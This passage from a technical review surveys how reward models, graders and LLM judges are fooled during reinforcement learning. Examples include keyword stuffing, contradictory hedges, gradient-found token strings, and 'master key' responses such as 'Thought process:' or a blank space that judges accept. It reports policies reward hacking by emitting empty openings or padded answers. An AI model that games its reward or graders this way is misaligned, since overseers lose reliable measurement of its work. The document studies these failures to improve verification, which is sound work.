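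*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) provides the best evidence that judges can handle negation. The study asked models a question and then its negated form, and a judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, assessed the answers in up to three separate calls. It checked whether the original answer was correct, then whether the answer to the negated question merely repeated it, and finally whether a new answer belonged to the right category. Its verdicts closely matched those of human annotators. The second check only compares two answers, though, so a judge can get it right without understanding the word "not". The study supports asking judges narrow questions, but it doesn't measure how often a judge accepts "the drug does not lower blood pressure" when the reference answer is the opposite.

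### *Reward Under Attack*

A negation test alone could make a bad verifier look good, because a verifier that rejects every rewritten output also rejects every negated one. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) therefore used two kinds of edit in *Reward Under Attack*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML. Some edits preserved the meaning of a solution and should have left its reward unchanged. Others made the solution wrong or unsuited to the question and should have lowered its reward.

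The verifiers were process reward models, which are language models trained to score each step of a solution. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so its reward is the score of the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first wrong step, and its reward is the lowest score of any step.

GPT-4o wrote the edits to solutions from ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical reasoning in which people have marked the errors. GPT-4o also checked the edits, and people reviewed the pairs of original and edited solutions whose rewards differed by more than 0.5. The table gives the average change in reward for the 7-billion-parameter version of each verifier. Rewards run from 0 to 1.

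| Edit | Reward should | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | stay the same | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | stay the same | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it more concise | stay the same | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder text within a step | stay the same | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | fall | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | fall | −0.85 | −0.45 |
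| Insert an unfounded assumption | fall | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | fall | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both verifiers were very stable under rewording, but their sensitivity to errors varied much more. The Qwen verifier usually gave a much lower reward when the numbers no longer matched, but removing the question barely affected its reward. Inserting assumptions changed its reward by −0.78 on average, though the reward often fell by the full amount and often hardly fell at all.

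The verifiers may have been right to react weakly to some of the edits. One edit adds "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" to a remainder calculation, which need not make the result wrong. Qwen's average reward fell further than Skywork's, which doesn't support the paper's claim that the two have opposite weaknesses, with Skywork reliably penalising unrelated questions and Qwen largely failing to do so. None of the eight edits was a plain negation, so the table shows uneven sensitivity to meaning in general.

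A second experiment used the verifiers' gradients to search for token strings that raise the reward of flawed solutions to problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. The researchers optimised each string on eight solutions from 2024 and tested it on eight from 2025. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork verifier, a 100-token string raised the average reward on the 2025 solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. Such strings consisted largely of connecting words like "Therefore" and formatting tokens. The reward rose only from 0.320 to 0.377 for the larger Skywork verifier and fell from 0.287 to 0.245 for Qwen's verifier.

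The Qwen verifier resisted this search but was still exploited in training. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the 2024 problems with a process reward model as the only reward. With the Qwen verifier, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to 0%. The policy learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Because this verifier's reward is the lowest step score, a policy can avoid losing reward by making no mathematical claims.

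With the smaller Skywork verifier, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To see how much of the reward came from style, the researchers reworded its solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics, then scored them again.

| Outputs scored by the Skywork verifier | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
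| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |

Training raised the reward by 0.395, and rewording removed 43% of that gain (0.169). The remaining 57% is not necessarily an improvement in correctness, because the policy could solve hardly any of the problems it trained on. The verifier may have been rewarding wrong content as well as a certain style.

The loss of 0.169 is also much larger than the 0.02 drop from rephrasing in the first experiment. Part of the difference could come from the verifiers, since the first experiment used the larger Skywork model. But training reinforces whatever wording the verifier scores too highly, so a verifier that is stable on ordinary solutions can still be unstable on those a trained policy writes.

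These runs were a severe test because a policy that almost never solves a problem gives the verifier few correct outputs to reward. A stronger policy might have gained more from solving the problems than from exploiting the verifier, but the study didn't include one.

### Stability and sensitivity as a pair

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define the two properties for any judge:

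- Stability is the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that preserves the correct verdict.
- Sensitivity is the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that changes the correct verdict.

A judge that accepts everything has a stability of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while one that reverses its verdict after any edit has a stability of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Neither would be useful as a verifier. The two values average 0.5 in both cases, so reporting only the average would hide the difference between the judges.

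Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits widened a claim, for example from one river basin to all basins, and others removed a hedge such as "may" or added an intensifier. Three people labelled the edits without knowing which sentence was the original, and an edit counted only if most of them agreed it had the intended effect. Each judge gave a graded score, and the researchers set the cut-off so that every judge had a stability of at least 0.90, which made their sensitivities comparable.

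On average, stability was 0.945 and sensitivity was 0.319. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 0.561, and the least sensitive, Llama 4 Scout, 0.093. Judges responded to 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier but 21.0% of those that removed a hedge. *HARVE* (2026) found a related weakness in reward models that output a single score. One of them preferred a properly hedged answer to the same answer without hedges in only 21.43% of pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing. These edits are subtler than a negation, so the figures don't show how often judges miss a "not".

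Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to negation in *Judge Reliability Harness*. They rewrote responses so that the correct label flipped while the topic and structure stayed the same. They gave these and ordinary paraphrases to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Llama Maverick model. The table shows how often these four judges gave the expected verdict on two safety benchmarks.

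| Benchmark | Flipped label, mean (range) | Paraphrase, mean (range) |
|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS | 50.0% (30–70%) | 57.5% (40–70%) |
| HarmBench | 63.3% (53.3–80%) | 71.7% (66.7–80%) |

On a yes-or-no verdict, 50% is no better than guessing. However, each benchmark supplied only ten original samples, and no person had to correct the rewritten responses before the judges saw them. The paraphrase column also combines disagreement with the original label and verdicts that change after paraphrasing. A judge that disagreed with the original label would be marked wrong on the paraphrase even if its verdict never changed.

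Other judges have had stable but low accuracy. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested whether GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 could find the faulty step in records of failed tasks. Their accuracy on the original records was 61.1% and 58.6%, respectively. Rewording the faulty step changed those figures by +1.40 and +0.35 percentage points, both within the margin of error.

Running the pair of tests takes some care:

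- Start from correct outputs that the verifier accepts, so that a changed verdict after a negation means a proper rejection.
- Have people check the edits. In Chen and colleagues' first batch, fillers such as "as is well known" changed what the sentence claimed in 67.4% of 46 padded items, by the annotators' majority verdict.
- Submit identical inputs more than once. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that judges sometimes disagree with themselves, and this noise can look like sensitivity to wording.
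- Reword the output and keep the judge's instruction fixed. Rewording the instruction is a separate test, which JudgeSense covers.

For the drug example, the verifier should accept "blood pressure falls with this medicine" and reject "the drug never lowers blood pressure". A word-overlap check with an F1 threshold of 0.6 gets both wrong.

### Outputs that assert a claim and its denial

An output may also contain both the correct answer and its opposite, such as "The drug lowers blood pressure. The drug does not lower blood pressure." Unlike a plain negation, this output includes the whole correct answer, so a verifier that only checks for the reference claim will accept it.

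Scoring claims separately does not fully solve this. One of the output's two contradictory claims matches the reference, so its precision is 1/2. The output also contains everything in the reference, so its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67. If a policy has a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether the drug works, giving one answer scores either 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5, while asserting both always scores 0.67. Asserting both therefore scores higher on average unless the policy's chance of guessing correctly is at least two-thirds.

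The grading instruction has to specify how to treat such outputs, and should first state whether the question has one correct answer or several. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses a different instruction for each case. For single-answer questions, its judge checks that the "main answer is correct and not contradicted", which rules out the drug output above. For questions with several correct answers, the instruction covers answers outside the correct set. A third instruction covers ambiguous questions, where giving one definite answer may be a mistake.

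The instruction also needs a rule for corrections, such as "It has no effect. No, that is wrong. It lowers blood pressure", just as it does for two marked final answers. A qualified answer, such as "it lowers blood pressure in adults but not in children", isn't contradictory, and whether it is correct depends on how much detail the reference requires. For lists, the instruction should specify whether one wrong item makes the whole answer wrong or only reduces the reward.

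In *Why Don't You Know?*, a human annotator agreed with the judge on 98.0% of single-answer outputs, 99.3% of multi-answer outputs and 100% of outputs to ambiguous questions, in samples of 50 per model and question type. The models that wrote these outputs had not been trained against the judge, so the samples may have contained few deliberate hedges. A developer can test the contradiction rule directly by adding a denial to outputs that the judge already accepts. If the judge still accepts them, it may work better to ask it separately whether the output asserts the reference claim and whether it also asserts anything incompatible with that claim. The output earns the reward only if the first answer is yes and the second is no, which requires a second judge call.

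## Pasted prompts and repeated keywords

Some verifiers give credit for words that an output shares with the question, the reference answer or a list of expected terms. This works on ordinary outputs, because a good answer usually contains many of those words. But a policy can supply the words without an answer, in three main ways:

- Copying the prompt supplies the vocabulary of the topic.
- Repeating one term raises any score that counts occurrences.
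- Listing every plausible term makes it likely that the expected ones appear somewhere.

Suppose the question is "What do pandas eat?" and the reference answer is "pandas eat bamboo". Recall is the share of the reference's words that the output contains. Precision is the share of the output's words that match the reference, where each reference word can match only once. F1 combines the two.

| Output | Correct? | Recall | Precision | F1 |
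|---|---|---|---|---|
| pandas eat bamboo | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| bamboo | yes | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| what do pandas eat | no | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| pandas pandas pandas pandas pandas pandas | no | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| pandas eat bamboo bread cheese pasta rice soup cake | no | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The list of foods has perfect recall, because adding words to an output can never lower its recall. Each wrong food lowers precision, so the list's F1 score is only 0.50. But the correct answer "bamboo" also has an F1 score of 0.50, and the pasted question scores higher than both.

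Hedging can still raise an F1 score, as with the two contradictory drug claims. Adding a word raises the expected score if the word's probability of matching is more than half the current F1. "Pandas eat grass" scores 0.67, so adding another food raises the expected score if that food has more than a one-in-three chance of being the right one.

### Essay graders

These outputs appeared in educational testing decades ago. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) developed a program called e-rater to score essays, including those in the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a graduate school admissions test. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited specialists in writing, linguistics, language testing and software to submit essays that e-rater would score too high or too low. Human readers also scored the essays.

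NCTE's *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by the National Council of Teachers of English, summarises the results. Human readers' scores were within one point of each other 92% of the time, while e-rater's were within one point of the readers' 65% of the time. When e-rater was wrong, it more often scored too high than too low. It gave its top score of 6 to some essays that readers scored very low. Some of these essays repeated whole paragraphs, and others used key phrases from the question but only agreed with it when the task was to analyse it.

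The 65% doesn't describe ordinary essays, because the contributors were trying to fool the program. NCTE also opposes machine scoring, but the abstract of the ETS report itself warns that e-rater may evaluate essays inaccurately if used alone. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), a short chapter on the same research, says that later versions of e-rater flag this kind of repetition and send the essay to human raters without scoring it.

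Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, describes a more extreme test. In 2014 he and three students wrote a program that turns one to three keywords into a gibberish essay, with sentences such as "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." He submitted 38 of these essays to a practice site for the GRE. Their scores ranged from 4 to 6 on a scale of 1 to 6, and 16 essays received a 6.

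The program supplied features that usually accompany good writing. E-rater estimated vocabulary quality from word length and rarity, and the development of the argument partly from the number and length of paragraphs. Perelman made the longer essays by mixing paragraphs from two texts generated from the same keywords. Of the 16 essays with top scores, 14 had between 950 and 999 words. This suggests that length helped, but the count covers only the top-scoring essays and doesn't separate the effect of length from that of vocabulary.

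An ETS study from the same year, which Perelman cites, found only a modest gain from longer, rarer words, but it replaced just 5% of the words in each essay. A test that makes small edits to genuine essays can therefore greatly underestimate the score that an output made entirely of rewarded features would earn.

ETS researchers later developed a flag for BABEL essays. Perelman objects that no student could run the generator during an exam, but students can memorise long words and pad their paragraphs, and the flag would probably miss this. He also points out that the newer e-rater still gave the flagged essays moderate to high scores. It still rewarded the same features, so the flag protected only against text that resembled the generator's.

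### Short-answer graders

A short-answer grader is meant to assess content, so it depends on keywords more directly. Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, used 25 methods to generate 25,000 wrong answers for a public dataset of ten school exam questions. One question asked how pandas and koalas are similar and how both differ from pythons. The table shows how some answers to it begin.

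| Method | Output |
|---|---|
| Random characters | fcwowtpmqalwkjxldrldvc |
| Words drawn from students' answers | vast are of in eat bear they leaves |
| List of nouns from the question and answers | panda eat bamboo koala eucalyptus python |
| Correct answer in random order | bamboo eucalyptus resources eats koalas need |
| Text from the language model GPT-2 | which is the same as eating a human |

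Ding and colleagues tested two graders trained on real answers. One was a classifier that used short sequences of characters and words, plus the answer's length. The other was a recurrent neural network. They counted an answer as rejected only if it scored zero, so an accepted answer may have received only partial credit.

On average, the classifier rejected about 77% of the wrong answers and the neural network only 53%. But the neural network agreed better with human graders on real answers, with a weighted kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.77 against 0.67 for the classifier. Selecting a grader by its performance on real answers would therefore have favored the one that was easier to fool.

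Both graders accepted answers more often when the words came from students' answers than from general English. Correct answers with their words shuffled were the hardest for the classifier to reject. According to the paper, a state-of-the-art grader accepted up to 60% of them. That figure depends on treating every shuffled answer as wrong, but a lenient teacher might understand "bamboo pandas eat like to" and give it credit.

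This doubt doesn't apply to strings of random characters. On one chemistry question, the classifier accepted more than 90% of random strings, including the one in the paper's title, because they contained pairs of letters such as "ns" and "kg" that also occur in correct answers. A trigger can be smaller than a word, so a tester who tries only plausible phrases would miss it.

Removing character sequences and single words from the classifier's features made it reject nearly all wrong answers of most kinds, but it then recognised fewer correct answers with spelling mistakes. Adding grammatical relations between words raised the rejection rate by less than two percentage points on average. The best compromise was to add shuffled answers to the training data as examples of wrong answers. *Get It Scored Using AutoSAS* (2020) uses a similar defence, giving the lowest grade to jumbled versions of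 highly graded answers.

Ding and colleagues also tried filtering answers before grading. One filter checked for a high share of non-words and blocked about 3.6% of real answers. Another used a language model to detect improbable text. It caught more of the wrong answers but blocked more than half of the real ones, so in training it would withhold reward from most correct outputs.

### Padding and an LLM-based grader

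Graders built on large language models (LLMs) can be less prone to rewarding length. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a grader from their own company, Acuity Insights. It scores students' responses to workplace and study situations on a scale of 1 to 5. An LLM identifies relevant features in the response, and a regression model turns them into a score. The researchers added text to 545 real responses and scored them again.

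| Text added to the response | Average length in words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 |
| A copy of the response | 107.4 | 2.82 |
| A statement of the skill being tested | 61.6 | 3.09 |
| A restatement of the scenario | 95.7 | 3.12 |
| A promise to be respectful and non-judgmental | 66.0 | 3.28 |

Duplicating the response lowered the score, although an earlier study of a different transformer-based grader found that duplication raised it by 0.93 on a six-point scale. Restating the scenario made almost no difference. The only addition that helped was the stock promise, which names behaviour the grader looks for. The standard deviation of the scores also fell from 1.17 to 1.02, which could mean that weak responses gained more than strong ones.

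A gain of 0.17 points matters little in a practice test, but GRPO can amplify a difference that small, and a policy can add the same promise to every output. Because Walsh and Ivan added their text to real responses, the experiment doesn't show how the grader would score a restated scenario or a stock phrase on its own.

### Keyword checks in instruction following

Instruction-following tasks often include constraints that a program can check, such as using a certain word a minimum number of times. Lambert and colleagues included such constraints in their RLVR training. A typical prompt might be "Explain how bread is made, using the word 'flour' at least five times." The check counts the word and returns 1 or 0, so the output "Flour flour flour flour flour" earns the full reward.

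A capable policy is unlikely to produce that output at the start of training, but training can still make its prose worse. Suppose four of eight outputs explain the process well but use "flour" four times. The other four add a final sentence that awkwardly repeats the word. The readable explanations get an advantage of −1 and the awkward ones +1. The reward doesn't measure readability, so only another part of the training setup can protect it, such as the penalty for moving away from the starting model or a second reward for quality.

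The form of the check determines how far the repetition is likely to go. If the check requires at least five uses of "flour", a sixth adds no reward. If every use is rewarded, there is no such limit, and an output with 50 uses would score higher than one with five. A keyword-presence check requires only one use of each word, but if the list of required words is long, a model may still add a final sentence that names them all.

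The program counted correctly in all of these cases. The output is a false positive only if "correct" includes being a useful explanation, in which case more accurate counting won't help.

### Rubrics that reward mentions

The same distinction applies to a judge with a rubric. Consider the output "Warfarin, aspirin, bleeding" and two possible criteria for a medical question:

- "States that taking warfarin with aspirin raises the risk of bleeding." The output doesn't state this, so a judge that gives credit has made a mistake.
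- "Mentions warfarin, aspirin and bleeding." The output does mention all three, so the judge is right and the criterion is too weak.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured judges' mistakes by having stronger judges apply the same rubrics to the same outputs. They measured weaknesses in the rubrics by asking strong judges to compare outputs both with and without a rubric.

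They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own weighted criteria. A training judge, either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, decided which criteria to credit, and the reward was the weight of the credited criteria divided by the total weight. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the outputs for evaluation only.

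Before training, the researchers compared each candidate judge with the panel's majority verdict on outputs from the untrained policy. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of the medical criteria and 75.8% of the science criteria. In 10.3% of all medical cases and 19.8% of all science cases, it credited a criterion that the panel rejected. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92.1% of the criteria in both subjects and wrongly gave credit in 4.8% of all medical cases and 5.5% of all science cases.

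#### The exploitation rate

During training, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at what the policy had just gained. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is

weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

If the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the first, the exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%. The denominator is the total weight of the newly credited criteria, so this is not a false-positive rate.

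| Training judge | Subject | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. On medical questions, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, the two rewards stayed close together. Larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

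The increase is more informative than the starting level. A criterion counts as newly credited each time the judge credits it after rejecting it, so an inconsistent judge adds doubtful cases to the calculation even when the policy hasn't learned anything. This could help explain why GPT-4o-mini's rate was already 39% at the first check, though it wouldn't by itself explain the rise to 65%.

A panel rejection also doesn't always mean that the judge was wrong. On separate medical answers graded by experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's unanimous verdict did, scoring 80.2 to the panel's 80.5 on a scale of 0 to 100 (macro-F1, which weights passes and failures equally). GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. The gap between the two training judges is convincing, but some of GPT-OSS-120B's remaining "exploitation" may be disagreement between judges of similar quality. Each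 configuration also had only one training run.

Results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, support the main comparison. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The paper describes this fall as 25% of the earlier gain, but its scores give 19%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the policy reached 0.319 and stayed near that level. The exploited errors slowed and partly reversed the gains made with the weaker judge, but that policy still improved overall.

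#### Which criteria the judges credited wrongly

The four runs contained 53,447 wrong credits. GPT-5.4 described the cause of each, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into categories. The shares below come from the paper, except the two smallest, which are calculated from its totals. The examples are illustrations.

| What the judge overlooked | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A required part is missing | 32.9% | Names warfarin but not aspirin |
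| The output is on topic but lacks the claim | 21.1% | Discusses bleeding without stating the risk |
| The output never states the claim | 17.9% | Calls a symptom serious, and the judge infers advice to see a doctor |
| A reason or qualification is missing | 16.6% | Recommends a blood test without the required reason |
| A related concept replaces the right one | 8.3% | Describes type 2 diabetes instead of type 1 |
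| There are too few items | 3.1% | Lists two symptoms instead of three |

The on-topic category is closest to keyword stuffing, because the output gets credit for a claim by using related vocabulary. The larger category, missing parts, is more surprising. The judge credited incomplete outputs even though the grading instruction required it to reject a criterion unless the output met every part, with an exception for examples introduced by phrases such as "including".

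GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were similar for both judges and changed little during training. The policy seems to have produced more of the existing kinds of error and no new kind. A tester could therefore have found the main kinds before training by examining the untrained policy's outputs that the judges wrongly credited, though the initial frequency of these errors would not have predicted how much they would increase.

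#### A warning sign without a reference panel

Grading every criterion with three expensive models is often impractical. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore tested a measure that uses only the policy and the rubrics. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled outputs, and calculated the probability the same policy assigned to those outputs with and without the rubric. The difference, averaged per token, is the self-internalization gap. It approaches zero as the policy becomes more likely to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

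Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the gap stopped improving midway through training while the training reward kept rising, so it is useful for deciding when to stop training. It doesn't show which criteria the judge credits wrongly, and because it takes the rubric as the target, it doesn't protect against a bad rubric.

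### When the rubric is the problem

Training with the stronger judge still produced worse medical answers, according to the panel's comparisons without rubrics. In those comparisons, the panel members preferred the untrained policy's answer on 78.4% of questions, but when they used the rubrics, they preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8%. The table gives their average ratings without rubrics, on a scale of 1 to 7.

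| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics encouraged this, because 90.2% of their weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. The policy went from satisfying 27.6% of the presence criteria to 42.5%, but from 51.6% of the avoidance criteria to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers increased most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

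Longer answers contained more false claims, but not necessarily a higher proportion of false claims. When the policy satisfied more presence criteria on a question, its answer tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the error rate was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria satisfied (−0.01). A patient might still be worse off with five errors among 50 claims than with two among 20, though the error rate is 10% in both.

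The ratings without rubrics have their own bias. The judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to prefer a short accurate answer over a long list with several mistakes, which may explain some of their preference for the untrained policy. The results still show that two reasonable definitions of quality can produce opposite rankings of the same answers, and that the rubric covered only one of them.

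Judge quality still matters when the rubric is incomplete. On medical questions, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge. On science questions, it fell by 1.65 points with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B. Even with the stronger judge, judges without rubrics didn't prefer the resulting answers to the original ones.

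### Defences and the correct answers they reject

One defence against prompt copying is to score only words that don't appear in the question. In the panda example, "bamboo" would then be the only scored word in the reference. The pasted question would get an F1 of 0, both correct answers would get 1, and the list of foods would get 2 × 1/(1 + 7) = 0.25. But this rule fails on "Which is larger, 9 or 12?" because the question contains the correct answer, so the rule would ignore it.

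Developers can instead remove long runs of copied words and grade the rest, so an output that only repeats the prompt gets no reward. This is safer than rejecting every output that contains a copied run, which would penalise a correct answer that quotes the question first. But it would still reject a correct answer to "Which sentence in the passage gives the cause?", so tasks that require quotation need an exception.

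ETS sends suspicious essays to human raters, but a training run samples too many outputs for people to read them all. Giving flagged outputs no reward discourages copying, but it also discourages correct answers that the detector flags by mistake. Leaving flagged outputs out of the update avoids penalizing those correct answers, but does not discourage copying.

A count cap limits the benefit of repetition by giving no more credit once a term has appeared a set number of times. This doesn't penalize correct outputs as long as the verifier only ignores the extra uses. If it rejects outputs above the cap, it will also reject a long explanation that needs the same technical term in every paragraph. Setting the limit as a share of all words is fairer to long answers, but a policy can evade it by adding unrelated text.

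Neither copy detection nor a cap stops an output from listing many different keywords once each. To catch such lists, the criterion has to require a relation between the keywords. For example, "Explains that pandas and koalas each depend mainly on one plant, while pythons do not" is harder to satisfy with a list than "mentions bamboo and eucalyptus". However, a strict judge may then reject a correct answer that describes all three diets without stating the contrast, while a lenient one may infer the contrast from a list, which is one of the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

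Splitting a criterion into parts helps a judge notice when one is missing, but it can also remove the relation between them. "Warfarin with aspirin raises the risk of bleeding" could become three separate checks for warfarin, aspirin and bleeding, and an output that only lists those words would pass all three. The relation should therefore be a separate criterion, with enough weight that mentioning the words alone earns little reward.

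Adding criteria that penalise false or irrelevant statements would address the imbalance in the medical rubrics. HealthBench gives such criteria 22.5% of the weight, and the policy trained with the stronger judge lost 0.24 points in overall quality on it, compared with 1.02 on the original medical questions. This is weak evidence that rebalancing would work, because the two sets of questions differ in other ways and the policy never trained on HealthBench's rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues propose testing it directly by changing the weights or adding penalties during training. Penalties also require an accurate judge, since penalising unfamiliar but true statements as errors would train the policy to omit them.

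## Empty responses and opening phrases that judges accept

A judge can also reward an output that contains neither an answer nor any words from the question. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when a training run failed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, using the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to compare each output with a reference answer. The outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the policy moved rapidly away from the starting model.

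The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It responded to 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:". Another 3% of the outputs were "Let's solve this problem step by step." and nearly all the rest were similar openings. The judge accepted about 90% of these outputs. A policy that tried to answer the questions would have needed about 90% accuracy to earn the same reward.

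The policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained against a process reward model ended up producing a similar phrase, but that reward model had no reference answer. The judge in this run had a reference answer in its prompt and only had to check whether the output matched it.

### Ten responses without an answer

To find out how common the problem was, Zhao and colleagues submitted ten fixed responses to a range of judges:

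- a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon
- "Thought process:" and "Let's solve this problem step by step."
- "Solution" and its equivalents in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish

These empty responses and opening phrases are called master keys because the same one works on many questions and many judges. None contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive.

The questions came from three mathematical sets (GSM8K, the harder high-school problems of MATH, and AIME) and two sets covering general knowledge and reasoning (Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning). General-purpose judges all received the same prompt, with instructions to reject any solution that was "unclear, incomplete, or ambiguous". Judges that other teams had trained for verification, such as General-Verifier and Omni-Judge, received their own standard prompts.

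| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate | Where the highest rate occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | Blank space, AIME |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | Blank space, AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Solution", AIME |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | "Thought process:", Multi-subject RLVR |
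| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | Blank space, MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |

For training, the highest rate matters more than the average, because a policy can exploit a verifier with just one response that it wrongly accepts. General-Verifier has the second-lowest average in the table because it almost always rejected eight of the ten responses, but it accepted the other two, "Thought process:" and the blank space, on more than half of the MATH questions.

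The ranking of judges also depends on the questions. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 4.7% of the responses on GSM8K and 28.2% on AIME, while GPT-4o accepted 21.5% on GSM8K and 3.6% on AIME. A developer who tested both judges on only one of these benchmarks would choose the judge that performs worse on the other.

Small changes in wording can also affect how often a judge accepts a phrase. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to three of the English keys and tried six of them on GPT-4o. On GSM8K, it accepted "Solution" 40.1% of the time, "Solution:" 36.6%, "The solution" 7.6% and "Let's do this step by step." 50%. A list of known master keys therefore includes only some of the phrases that work, and blocking exactly those phrases would leave close variants available to the policy.

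### Retests on newer judges

These judges date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Two later studies tried some of the same responses on newer models, but only those with publicly available weights, so their results don't show how the latest judges from OpenAI or Anthropic would behave.

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) submitted all ten master keys to Qwen3-30B, a model from the generation after Qwen2.5. At least one key fooled it on 79% to 98% of the questions, depending on the question set. Counting a question when any of the ten keys works gives a rate at least as high as the best single key's, so these figures aren't comparable with the averages in the table, but they do show that the newer generation still had the weakness.

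Two Qwen models released in 2026 did much better on the one master key tried on them in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026). On 471 mathematics problems, Qwen3.6-35B accepted "Thought process:" 3.2% of the time and Qwen3.8-27B 1.5%. But Qwen3.6-35B accepted a single opening brace, "{", on 84.7% of the problems. The brace comes from a separate set of patterns, not the ten master keys. Huang and colleagues had tried that set, which includes symbols and gibberish, on verifiers of mathematical answers. Retesting Qwen3.6-35B with only the old keys might have made it look safe.

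Changing the prompt can affect these rates as much as changing the model. Zhao and colleagues found that General-Verifier accepted up to 87% of responses and Omni-Judge up to 54%, but in the test by Li and colleagues, the ten keys fooled each judge on at most 0.4% of questions. Li and colleagues took the verdict from the judge's first token, whereas General-Verifier's standard prompt includes an instruction to reason first, which may explain part of the gap. A false-positive rate therefore applies to a judge used with a particular prompt and a particular way of reading its verdict.

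### Do large judges solve the question themselves?

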